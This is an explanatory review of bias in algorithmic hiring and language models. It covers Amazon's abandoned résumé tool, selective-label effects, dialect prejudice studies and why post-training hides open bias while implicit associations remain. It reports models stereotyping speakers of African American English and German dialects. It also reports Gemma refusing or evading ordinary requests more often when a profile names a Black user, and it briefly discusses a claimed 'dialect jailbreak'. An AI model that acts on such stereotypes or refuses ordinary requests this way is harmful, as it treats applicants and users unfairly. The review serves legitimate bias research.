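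By 2015, Amazon had realised that the system wasn't rating applicants for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had identified, but Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the programs wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017.

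Later accounts often simplify why the project ended. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* attributes the decision to Amazon's inability to rule out further discrimination. Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, that its results were almost random, and that executives lost hope in it. The trade publication Recruiter likewise reported in *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) that the project never returned strong candidates.

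The tool's effect on anyone's application is also unclear. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. *Recruiter* understood that the tool never got beyond a trial. None of these accounts identifies a woman who lost a job because of the tool.

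The usual explanation for the bias, that most of the résumés came from men, is also incomplete. If a model learns to predict who was hired, and the employer hired women and men at the same rate, the word "women's" won't predict rejection, even if few women applied. The penalty could have come from biased hiring decisions, or from a method that rewarded similarity to past résumés, in which case the shortage of women alone would be enough to cause it. Dastin's article doesn't specify what the models predicted, so we can't tell which happened.

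### Applicants whose outcomes are missing

An employer learns how well someone does a job only by hiring them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. A developer who wants to predict performance has to decide how to handle the applicants the employer rejected. Rambachan and Roth show that this decision can determine whether a model copies the employer's bias or reverses it.

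Here is an invented example of their argument. Two groups have identical written records, but managers also notice something at interview that the records leave out, such as how clearly a person explains their work. In each group, a third of applicants are strong on this quality and have an 80% chance of doing the job well. Another third are average, with a 60% chance, and the rest are weak, with a 40% chance. Managers hire the strong and average applicants from group A, but only the strong ones from group B. Depending on the target, a model trained on their records gives these estimates:

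| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the applicant was hired | 67% | 33% |
| Good performance, counting everyone not hired as a failure | 47% | 27% |
| Good performance, using only the people hired | 70% | 80% |
| True chance of good performance | 60% | 60% |

With either of the top two targets, the model reproduces the managers' bias. But when it is trained only on the people hired, it favours group B, because managers held B's applicants to a higher standard, so those they hired were better on average. Rambachan and Roth prove a general version of this result, which they call bias reversal. The more prejudiced managers are against a group, the more the model favours it.

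This happens only if managers select people partly on something useful that the records omit, and their prejudice leads them to set a higher bar for one group. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the employer measures performance without bias. If managers underrate the work of the people they hire from group B, the model's preference for B shrinks and may disappear. Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with simulations based on New York police stops, so they did not show how often employers' records meet these conditions.

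### When a model can improve on recruiters

A model that learned from biased recruiters could still be fairer than they are, but whether this happens in practice is disputed. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) surveyed the research in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* and considered it an open question whether algorithmic hiring can be less biased than low-tech alternatives.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) provides some of the most detailed evidence. The study used 88,666 applications that a large US company received between 2016 and early 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers trained their models on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then compared the models' choices with the recruiters'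 among the 39,947 later applicants. Each model selected as many people for interview as the recruiters had.

Their standard model estimated the chance that the company would hire an applicant after an interview, and selected those with the highest estimates. To avoid simply copying the recruiters, it learned only from people who had been interviewed. The other model added a bonus for uncertainty:

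score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants whose combination of features is unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 30% and a bonus of 0.02, while another has 25% and 0.06. Their scores are about 0.34 and 0.37, so the second applicant gets the interview. The result goes into the training data and makes later estimates for similar applicants more certain. Computer scientists call this exploration, because the employer gives up some expected quality now to learn whom it has been overlooking.

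| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of people selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Female share of people selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models selected people who seemed much more likely to be hired than the recruiters' choices, and both selected more women. But among the people selected, the standard model cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the applicants.

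The standard model learned only from people who had reached an interview, yet it did not produce the reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. One likely reason is that the recruiters weren't good at spotting strengths that the data left out. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If the strict recruiters had been better at spotting such strengths, the company should have hired a larger share of the applicants they sent to interview, but it did not. The hiring decisions the model learned to predict could also have been biased.

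The hiring rates in the table depend on estimates for people who never had an interview. Li and colleagues inferred these people's chances from interviewed applicants with similar records, giving more weight to the kinds of people that recruiters seldom chose. In a second analysis, they used only interviewed applicants, whose outcomes they knew. They used another model to imitate the recruiters' preferences, then compared its top half of applicants with the exploring model's top half. The company had hired 17% of the applicants who were only in the exploring model's top half, compared with 6% of those who were only in the imitating model's.

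A third check used borderline applicants, who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter handled their application. Of those with high exploring scores, 8.5% were hired, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores. This difference is in the same direction but well within the margin of error.

Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs cut the Black and Hispanic share of its choices from 24% to 14%, still above their share of the recruiters' choices, and raised the Asian share from 43% to 63%. With those inputs, the model treated Asian applicants as more familiar because most applicants were Asian. Without that information, it gave them larger bonuses for their less common education and work histories. Removing group data can thus change who benefits from a model in ways that are hard to predict.

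Based on the published shares, the exploring model selected Asian applicants at only about 0.4 times the rate of Black and Hispanic applicants. That ratio is well below the four-fifths threshold, so an employer that used the model might remove one warning sign of discrimination but create another.

Li and colleagues tested the models only on old records, and the company never used them to choose whom to interview. They also measured an applicant's quality by whether the company hired them, so a model could score well by predicting which applicants biased interviewers would like. They had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Among those 180, the people recruiters were most likely to select were less likely to get a top rating, so there was no sign that recruiters were accepting lower hiring rates to find better workers.

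Match Score, a specialised model from the software company Eightfold, also learned from hiring data, with added safeguards against bias. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, its developers compared it with general language models, using redacted résumés of candidates from 2023 and 2024. They counted candidates as successful if they reached an on-site interview, received an offer or were hired. In random pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, Match Score would rank the successful one higher about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general models. Its lowest adverse impact ratio between racial groups was 0.96, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 for the general models.

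These results suggest that training on hiring records need not produce large gaps between groups. But the accuracy figure measures agreement with employers' decisions, which may be biased. The candidates came from Eightfold's own audit data, so some recruiters may have seen Match Score's ratings before deciding, which would make the tool look more accurate. The test also counted everyone at or above the median score as selected, which for Match Score meant more than 60% of candidates. The company that Li and colleagues studied interviewed about 5%, and a tool that treats groups almost equally when most candidates pass may not do so when few do.

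## What a model infers from dialect alone

An applicant's grammar can reveal their background even if the application contains no name, college or photograph. Language models see little everyday African American English (AAE) in training. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models judge people who write in AAE more negatively than people who write in Standard American English (SAE).

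Human listeners judge people by their dialect. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners rated a Black speaker giving an alibi as less trustworthy, less educated and more criminal when the alibi was in African American English. Other research found that speakers of African American English earn less than peers who speak Standardized American English.

### How matched guise probing works

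In a matched guise experiment, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the character of each speaker. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the listeners with a language model and the recordings with tweets. Their method, matched guise probing, has four steps:

1. Take a tweet in AAE and its translation into SAE. The researchers used an existing collection of 2,019 such pairs. In one pair, "they be feelin too real" becomes "they feel too real".
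2. Insert the AAE tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be".
3. Record the probability the model gives to each of 37 adjectives, such as "lazy" or "brilliant", as the next word.
4. Repeat this with the SAE tweet and compare the two probabilities for each adjective.

The association score of an adjective x is the average log ratio over all n pairs:

q(x) = (1/n) × sum of log [ P(x | AAE tweet) / P(x | SAE tweet) ]

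Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6% after one AAE tweet and 0.4% after its SAE translation. The natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is 0.41. If the model gives 0.5% after both versions of a second tweet, that pair contributes 0, and the score for "lazy" is the average of the two, 0.20. AAE therefore made "lazy" about 22% more likely on average. A positive score links the adjective with AAE, and a negative score with SAE. How common an adjective is overall doesn't affect its score, because it changes both probabilities by the same factor.

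The wording of a prompt can change a model's predictions, so the researchers averaged over nine versions of the unfinished sentence. They also ran the test on unrelated AAE and SAE tweets, since real applicants don't write the same message. The results were similar overall, and the article combines them. It covers 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and the older RoBERTa and T5.

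### Stereotypes from the 1930s

The adjectives come from surveys, published in 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012, in which Americans chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. To compare covert bias with overt bias, Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models about race directly, using prompts such as "A person who is Black tends to be". The table shows the five adjectives most strongly linked to African Americans or to AAE.

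| Source | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| 1933 survey | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| 2012 survey | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-3.5, race named | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| GPT-3.5, AAE text | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

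The researchers then measured how highly each model ranked the adjectives that people had chosen in each survey. A perfect match would score 1, and a random ranking would score 0.16 on average. With AAE text, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 survey and 0.23 against the 2012 survey. The rankings from GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 also matched the 1933 survey most closely and the 2012 survey least closely. GPT-4 is not included in this comparison because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely words.

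Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any recorded in people. That comparison is less reliable than the one between covert and overt bias. The people surveyed chose words to describe a group, while the association score measures how much more likely a word becomes when the text is in AAE rather than SAE. A word can therefore top the list even if its probability is low in both cases. The researchers measured the models' overt stereotypes with the same kind of ratio, so the contrast between "brilliant" and "lazy" in GPT-3.5 is fair.

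### From adjectives to jobs

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the procedure with 84 occupations in place of the adjectives. The average association score was −0.046, so AAE made a typical occupation about 4–5% less likely. The occupations most strongly linked to SAE, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree. Those most strongly linked to AAE included cook, soldier and guard, as well as singer, musician and comedian.

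To check this pattern, the researchers compared the scores with prestige ratings from a 2012 US survey, which covered 65 of the occupations on a scale from 1 to 9. A regression gave a slope of −7.8, so an occupation whose association with AAE was 0.1 higher was rated about 0.8 points less prestigious on average. The association explained 19% of the variation in prestige.

This relationship comes mainly from the oldest models. The preprint of the article, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), gives separate figures for each model. The slope was clearly negative for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. For GPT-3.5 it was only −0.9, which could easily be chance (p = 0.3), partly because this model linked AAE so strongly with music and entertainment. The researchers couldn't run the regression on GPT-4. The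 best-known finding about jobs therefore has little support from the two models in the study that resemble today's chatbots.

The prompts also had the model guess what job the speaker has, not which job would suit them, for example by completing "What is her occupation? She is a". Discrimination has kept many AAE speakers out of prestigious professions, so some of these answers may be reasonable guesses about the jobs they hold. An employer who chose among applicants based on such guesses would still be extending that discrimination.

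A test of perceived intelligence is closer to a hiring judgement. The preprint reports that when the models completed "The person's IQ is" with "high" or "low", they chose "low" for 67.0% of AAE texts and 60.3% of SAE texts. The difference was larger in the newer models, GPT-3.5 (37% for AAE against 16% for SAE) and GPT-4 (95% against 83%). In invented criminal trials with a single tweet as the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of SAE speakers. Among convicted murderers, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of SAE speakers.

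### Dialect or careless writing

The paired tweets differ in more than dialect, so the models might have been reacting to spelling or tone. The translators changed the casual "cus" to "because" and added punctuation. They also made mistakes, such as translating "I'm finna go to sleep", which means "I'm about to go to sleep", as "I am finally going to sleep".

The preprint's test of single features is the best answer to this objection. Hofmann and colleagues wrote and compared short phrases that differed in just one feature of AAE, such as "she finna help" and the equally casual "she's gonna help". They measured stereotype strength, the average association score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of the other adjectives. It was positive for all eight features they tried. It was highest for "be" for habitual actions, as in "she be drinking", at 0.111, and lowest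 for a missing verb ending, as in "she sing", at 0.013.

They used the same measure to test other explanations:

| Comparison | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| AAE tweets | 0.097 |
| SAE tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
| Stories in AAE | 0.029 |
| The same stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| The same stories in Indian English | 0.006 (no clear effect) |
| Sentences with at least three AAE features | 0.069 |
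| Sentences with one AAE feature | 0.029 |

Each word in the error-filled tweets had a 25% chance of a random change, such as a missing letter or an extra word. These tweets had half the effect of African American English (AAE), so a general penalty for careless writing may explain part of the result. Some of the random changes, such as deleting "is", probably resembled AAE. The error "he am going", which doesn't occur in AAE, had no such effect.

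The researchers used the stories to test whether the models penalise all dialects equally. Appalachian English, which shares features such as "ain't" with AAE, had about half the effect of AAE. Together these tests are good evidence that the models respond to AAE in particular. But the researchers ran them only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, except for the comparison of sentences with many and few features, which also included GPT-3.5.

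### Larger models and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAE text better but had stronger covert stereotypes. According to the preprint, stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest T5 model to 0.113 in the largest, and from 0.118 in the smaller RoBERTa model to 0.166 in the larger. It hardly changed between the smallest and largest GPT-2 models (0.087 and 0.089). GPT-3.5, by far the largest model in this analysis, had the highest value, 0.187, but its training also differed.

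One of those differences was human feedback, post-training based on people's ratings of a model's answers. To study its effect, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model trained without it. Favourability in the table is the average rating of a model's top five adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
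| Favourability, race named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Stereotype strength, AAE text | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability, AAE text | −1.15 | −1.03 |

When the prompt named race, GPT-3.5 was much more positive than GPT-3. When the prompt used text in African American English, the differences between the models were small enough to be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism without removing it. Their data fit that explanation, but each figure is an average over only nine prompts, so the study could have missed a moderate change in covert bias. The comparison also involves only two commercial models, and outsiders can't check whether human feedback was the only thing OpenAI changed between them.

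### Newer models and direct comparison

These models are all old now. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the version of GPT-4 is from June 2023. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test three somewhat newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model they call GPT-4.0-mini.

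The researchers asked each model to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The model rated each tweet separately in one test and rated the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet together in the other. A screening tool can likewise score applicants one at a time or compare them directly.

The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, which is the average difference between the paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With separate ratings, the SAE tweets generally scored higher on good traits and lower on bad ones, mostly with small to medium effects. For articulation, d was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, but for determination it was below 0.2.

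Seeing the tweets together usually widened the gap. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. These are some of the average scores in that version of the test, with SAE first and AAE second:

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 2.12 / 3.02 |
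| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |

Part of the increase may come from the test's design. When the models rated two tweets together, the response form used the labels "Person 1" and "Person 2". The form for separate ratings didn't mention a person, so the models may have switched from judging a text to judging its writer. Llama also refused about 40% of the separate requests but only 11% of the joint ones, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. Two other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase.

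When two tweets have the same meaning, a model has little to compare except their language. Real applicants also differ in experience and skills, which could make dialect matter less. Even so, an employer who tests a tool on one application at a time could underestimate the bias it will show when it ranks applicants against each other.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama (training it further on a small set of examples). For each pair of tweets, they trained it to give both versions the scores it had given the SAE version. When Llama rated the tweets separately, the gap narrowed for half of the traits and widened for others. When it rated them together, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Training a model to treat dialects equally in one kind of task therefore doesn't guarantee that it will in another.

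A simpler remedy, instructing the model not to let dialect influence its ratings, reduced the gap in some cases where fine-tuning did not. However, its effect varied with the wording and from one run to the next.

### German dialects and job choices

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) extended this research from English tweets to German Wikipedia articles. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, and earlier studies found that dialect speakers earn less and face discrimination in hiring. The team took 350 articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German, and translated them into standard German with GPT-4o. A native speaker checked and corrected the translations.

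The researchers showed nine open models and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini a passage by "Writer A" and a passage by "Writer B", one in dialect and one in standard German. In one task, similar to a word-association test, each model assigned adjectives to the writers. In another, it wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a decision about them. For example, it had to send two job seekers to different stalls at a careers fair, one hiring psychiatrists and the other farmworkers.

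Each decision scored +1 if it matched the stereotype and −1 if it reversed it, so an unbiased model would average 0. On the questions about education, GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91, which means it gave the dialect writer the job that needs less education about 95% of the time. Bui and colleagues also compared larger and smaller models from the same family on six traits. In all 22 comparisons with a clear difference, the larger model again made more stereotyped decisions about dialect writers.

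The passages came from an encyclopedia, so the casual tone of tweets can't explain the results. Spelling errors don't explain them well either. The researchers randomly changed about half the words in the standard German passages, and in the adjective task the altered passages produced less bias than dialect for every trait except friendliness. The researchers didn't repeat this check for the job decisions.

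The 95% figure overstates how much dialect would matter in a real application. The model knew nothing else about the writers and had to assign one to each option, so even a slight preference could decide almost every case. In a real application for a psychiatrist's job, a medical degree would presumably matter more than a paragraph written in Bavarian.

GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, is the newest commercial model in any of these experiments. The results show that dialect bias persisted well beyond GPT-4, but they don't show how the strongest models of 2026 behave.

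### Naming the dialect or the race

Hofmann and colleagues found that models were far more positive when the prompt named race than when it contained African American English (AAE). Later researchers who named the dialect instead often found more bias than when the prompt contained text written in it. Bui and colleagues, for example, replaced dialect passages with descriptions such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". In their decision task, the two produced clearly different levels of bias in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the description produced more bias in 88% of those 52.

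Kondapally and colleagues kept the tweets and added a label naming each one's dialect. When the models rated two tweets together, the label increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. When they rated each tweet separately, it reduced the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

Both papers present these findings as contrary to the earlier work, but Hofmann and colleagues had named a race, and these researchers named a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop models from making negative statements about Black people but have probably done much less about dialects, as Bui and colleagues also suggest. If so, a recruiter's note that an applicant "speaks with a strong dialect" could do more harm than the applicant's own words.

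Stating a person's race can also have bad effects. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a profile that described the user, for example, as a Black man and a sales executive. Others had no profile but were written in AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The study also included a plain request in standard English.

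Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the profile described a Black man than when it described a white man. Nearly all of these refusals were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, and few mentioned a policy. There were 630 evasions when the profile stated that the man was Black, compared with 116 when the request was written in African American English (AAE).

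Haq and Saldías call the low refusal rate a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect lets users get around a model's safety training. But in their own data, the plain request in standard English produced 95 evasions, slightly fewer than AAE, so the low rate for AAE is probably due to the absence of a profile. Singlish, with only 16 evasions, fits their explanation better.

The experiment measured how well a model serves its user, so its results don't show how a tool would score an applicant, but they are relevant to employers whose chatbots answer applicants' questions. The AAE cue was a single line written for the test, beginning with "Yo", and may not represent how anyone would write to an employer.

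### Where dialect could enter an application

No experiment described here gave a model a complete job application and changed only the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that their trait ratings don't translate directly into decisions. A more direct test would pair one résumé with AAE and SAE versions of the same interview answers and count how often each version passes the cut-off.

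Dialect is unlikely to appear in a résumé, which consists mostly of job titles, dates and short phrases, with few full sentences in which someone might write "he be driving". Cover letters and written answers to application questions offer more room for it, but many applicants switch to standard English for formal writing. The few features that remain would probably affect a model less than a tweet full of them, since sentences with one AAE feature have a weaker effect than sentences with several.

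Messages to a recruiting chatbot are less formal, and applicants may not realise that a tool could score them. Hofmann and colleagues point to social media posts, which some screening systems already analyse. These posts are the closest match to the text in their experiments.

Recorded interviews may be the most important way dialect reaches a model, because people have less time to adjust their grammar when they speak. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, gave the model a transcript of each interview. How much dialect the model sees depends on the transcription software, which may preserve the speaker's grammar, replace it with standard forms or transcribe it incorrectly. A transcription error could make a good answer look confused before the model scores it.

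## Why post-training can remove open prejudice and leave hidden associations

In experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, human feedback seemed to improve what a model wrote about race when the prompt mentioned it, but not how the model judged text in African American English (AAE). A likely reason is that post-training works on answers people recognise as prejudiced, and many biased answers look harmless on their own.

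### How ratings change a model

Human ratings usually take the form of comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to reduce this penalty for each pair of answers:

penalty = −log σ(β × m)

m = log [P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)] − log [P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)]

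P is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this training began. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. At first, m is 0 and the penalty is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, m rises to 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.63.

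Suppose a user asks whether women make bad managers. Nearly all raters will prefer an answer that rejects the idea to one that agrees with it, so these comparisons consistently train the model to reject it. Now suppose the user asks whether Julia or Ben should run a workshop on budgeting. Neither answer is offensive, and raters have no consistent reason to prefer one, so their choices largely cancel out and leave in place whatever preference the model learned in pretraining. The bias shows only when someone collects hundreds of these answers and counts how often the model picks women and how often it picks men.

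Developers also train models on examples of offensive requests followed by refusals. A request to sort fourteen ordinary words into two groups has little in common with those examples. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024) argues that the resulting gaps are unsurprising, because post-training changes how a model responds to the kinds of prompts it covered but doesn't guarantee anything about other prompts. Developers also wouldn't want to erase every link between a group and an idea. For example, a model should probably still associate yoga more with women than with men.

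Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, measured both kinds of bias during this sort of training. They applied DPO to two small pretrained models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, using a public set of human ratings of harmlessness, and tested the models every 100 steps. In the indirect test, a model saw ten names or other words, five for each of two groups, and chose two to fill the blanks in a sentence, where one blank went with a word such as "good" and the other with a word such as "bad". In the direct test, the researchers asked the model whether it agreed with the stereotyped version of the sentence, which named the groups. Agreement fell almost to zero in both models, while the indirect score stayed within a steady range.

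They found a similar contrast in six finished models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives the lowest and highest share of stereotyped answers among the six:

| Stereotype | Indirect test | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | 0.73 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.55 |
| Gender and career or family | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.00 to 0.38 |
| Age | 0.45 to 0.86 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
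| Race | 0.27 to 0.46 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The race scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that picked two names at random would score 0.28. The models also sometimes showed bias on direct questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, agreed with 55% of the stereotyped sentences about occupations.

### The word-association test

The best-known evidence comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first gave GPT-4 three standard tests of open bias. One used questions that the accompanying text didn't answer, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, hadn't worked hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked the information 98% of the time. In the other two, it wrote about different groups in a similar tone and treated them almost identically in 70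 yes-or-no decisions. The researchers ran these tests only on GPT-4, so the results don't show whether the other models in the study had as little open bias.

They then adapted the Implicit Association Test for chatbots. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word. Half of the words fit the stereotype of one group, and half fit the stereotype of the other. The score is:

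bias = N(a, Xa) / [N(a, Xa) + N(a, Xb)] + N(b, Xb) / [N(b, Xa) + N(b, Xb)] − 1

Here a is Julia, b is Ben, Xa is the set of words about weddings, Xb is the set about the office, and N counts how many words from a set the model gave to a name. Suppose the model gives Julia six wedding words and two office words, and gives Ben one wedding word and five office words. The bias is then 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 ≈ 0.58. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype for every word, 0 means there was no overall pattern, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype for every word.

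The article's example of a milder result doesn't follow this formula. Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben gets six of the seven office words, so the formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The article reports 0.29, which comes from dividing by the number of words of each kind (3/7 + 6/7 − 1). Some later researchers also score the test that way, so small differences between papers may come only from the scoring method.

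Bai and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They covered 21 stereotypes, nine about race, four about gender or sexual orientation, three about religion, and five about health or age. Across 33,600 prompts, the average bias score was clearly above zero, and larger models tended to score higher. They count 19 of the 21 stereotypes as showing bias, though one of those biases favoured gay people.

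The highest scores came from prompts that paired the words "black" and "white" with unpleasant words, guilt or weapons. In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". The bias about school subjects was milder. In a typical answer, GPT-4 assigned five of seven sciences to "boy" and five of seven humanities to "girl", which gives a score of 0.43.

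The models linked African and Arab names with unpleasant words less strongly than they linked the word "black", and showed no such bias for Asian or Hispanic names. The results for names matter more for hiring, because nearly every application includes a name and few describe the applicant as Black.

### The paired decision test

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions followed the same stereotypes. They had each model write short profiles of two people and then assign each person one of two roles. In the hiring version, GPT-4 profiled a Black candidate and a white candidate, and tended to recommend that the white candidate apply to be an executive and the Black candidate a secretary. It also steered applicants with Hispanic, Asian and Arab names towards lower-status jobs. In another version, a married couple called Julia and Ben were to lead one workshop on weddings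 and one on management, and GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop.

The score is the share of decisions that go against the marginalised group, so an unbiased model would average 0.5. Across the eight models, the researchers found bias in 19 of the 21 areas, and again one of these biases favoured gay people. Among the decisions involving race, hiring showed the strongest bias. The decisions were less biased overall than the word lists and varied more.

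The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but never refused to sort the word lists, which fits the idea that refusal training doesn't cover such tasks. When asked to check its own answers, GPT-4 mostly failed to detect the bias. A human rater who saw only one of these answers might well miss it too.

Much of the bias depended on making the model compare two people. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 for a yes or no about one person, it was about as willing to recommend members of marginalised groups for favourable roles as anyone else:

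| GPT-4 said yes to | Marginalised groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable roles | 97% | 93% |
| Unfavourable roles | 85% | 59% |

However, it recommended marginalised groups for unfavourable roles far more often. An employer who checked only whether a tool would accept women or Black applicants for good jobs would miss this difference.

The decision test doesn't fully simulate hiring, because the language model invents the people it judges, while real applicants supply their own records. If GPT-4 writes that Ben has a background in business, giving him the management workshop follows from that profile, and the stereotype may have entered when GPT-4 wrote it.

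### Reading "black" as a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that post-training can even strengthen these associations. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, which is post-training intended to make a model's behaviour fit human values. They wrote 9,232 direct and indirect prompts, matched for similar wording and length. An indirect prompt asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". A direct prompt asked how much it agreed that black is related to revolver and white to wallet.

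| | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | about 0% |
| Indirect: matches "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model interprets "black" as a colour, so the prompt doesn't trigger the caution the model learned about race. Their other prompts support this. The indirect figure hardly changed, at 93.6%, when they made it explicit that the words were colours, but it dropped to 38.5%, below the neutral point, when they used names such as DeShawn and Jake.

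They looked for the same effect inside a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They copied its internal state for "black" and "white" from the word-matching prompts into a question that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Then they measured how the two answers changed:

race-blind score = change in P(colour) − change in P(race)

A positive score means the copied state leads the model towards "colour". The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt explicitly labelled the words as colours (0.189). With names, it scored −0.345. Before alignment, the model scored −0.022, close to an even balance.

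To test whether this was the cause, the researchers made the aligned 8B model treat the words as racial. Replacing its internal state with one taken from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the indirect bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that interpret "black" and "white" as races lowered it to 42.4%. Fine-tuning only the earlier layers worked equally well and did less damage. The model then failed to give a clear answer to 3.7% of the questions in a separate bias test, compared with 16.8% after fine-tuning every layer.

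These experiments are good evidence that how a model interprets the word affects its answer, but weaker evidence about why alignment hides bias. The aligned 8B model agreed with 61.1% of the stereotyped statements when asked directly, so unlike the 70B model, it had never become openly unbiased.

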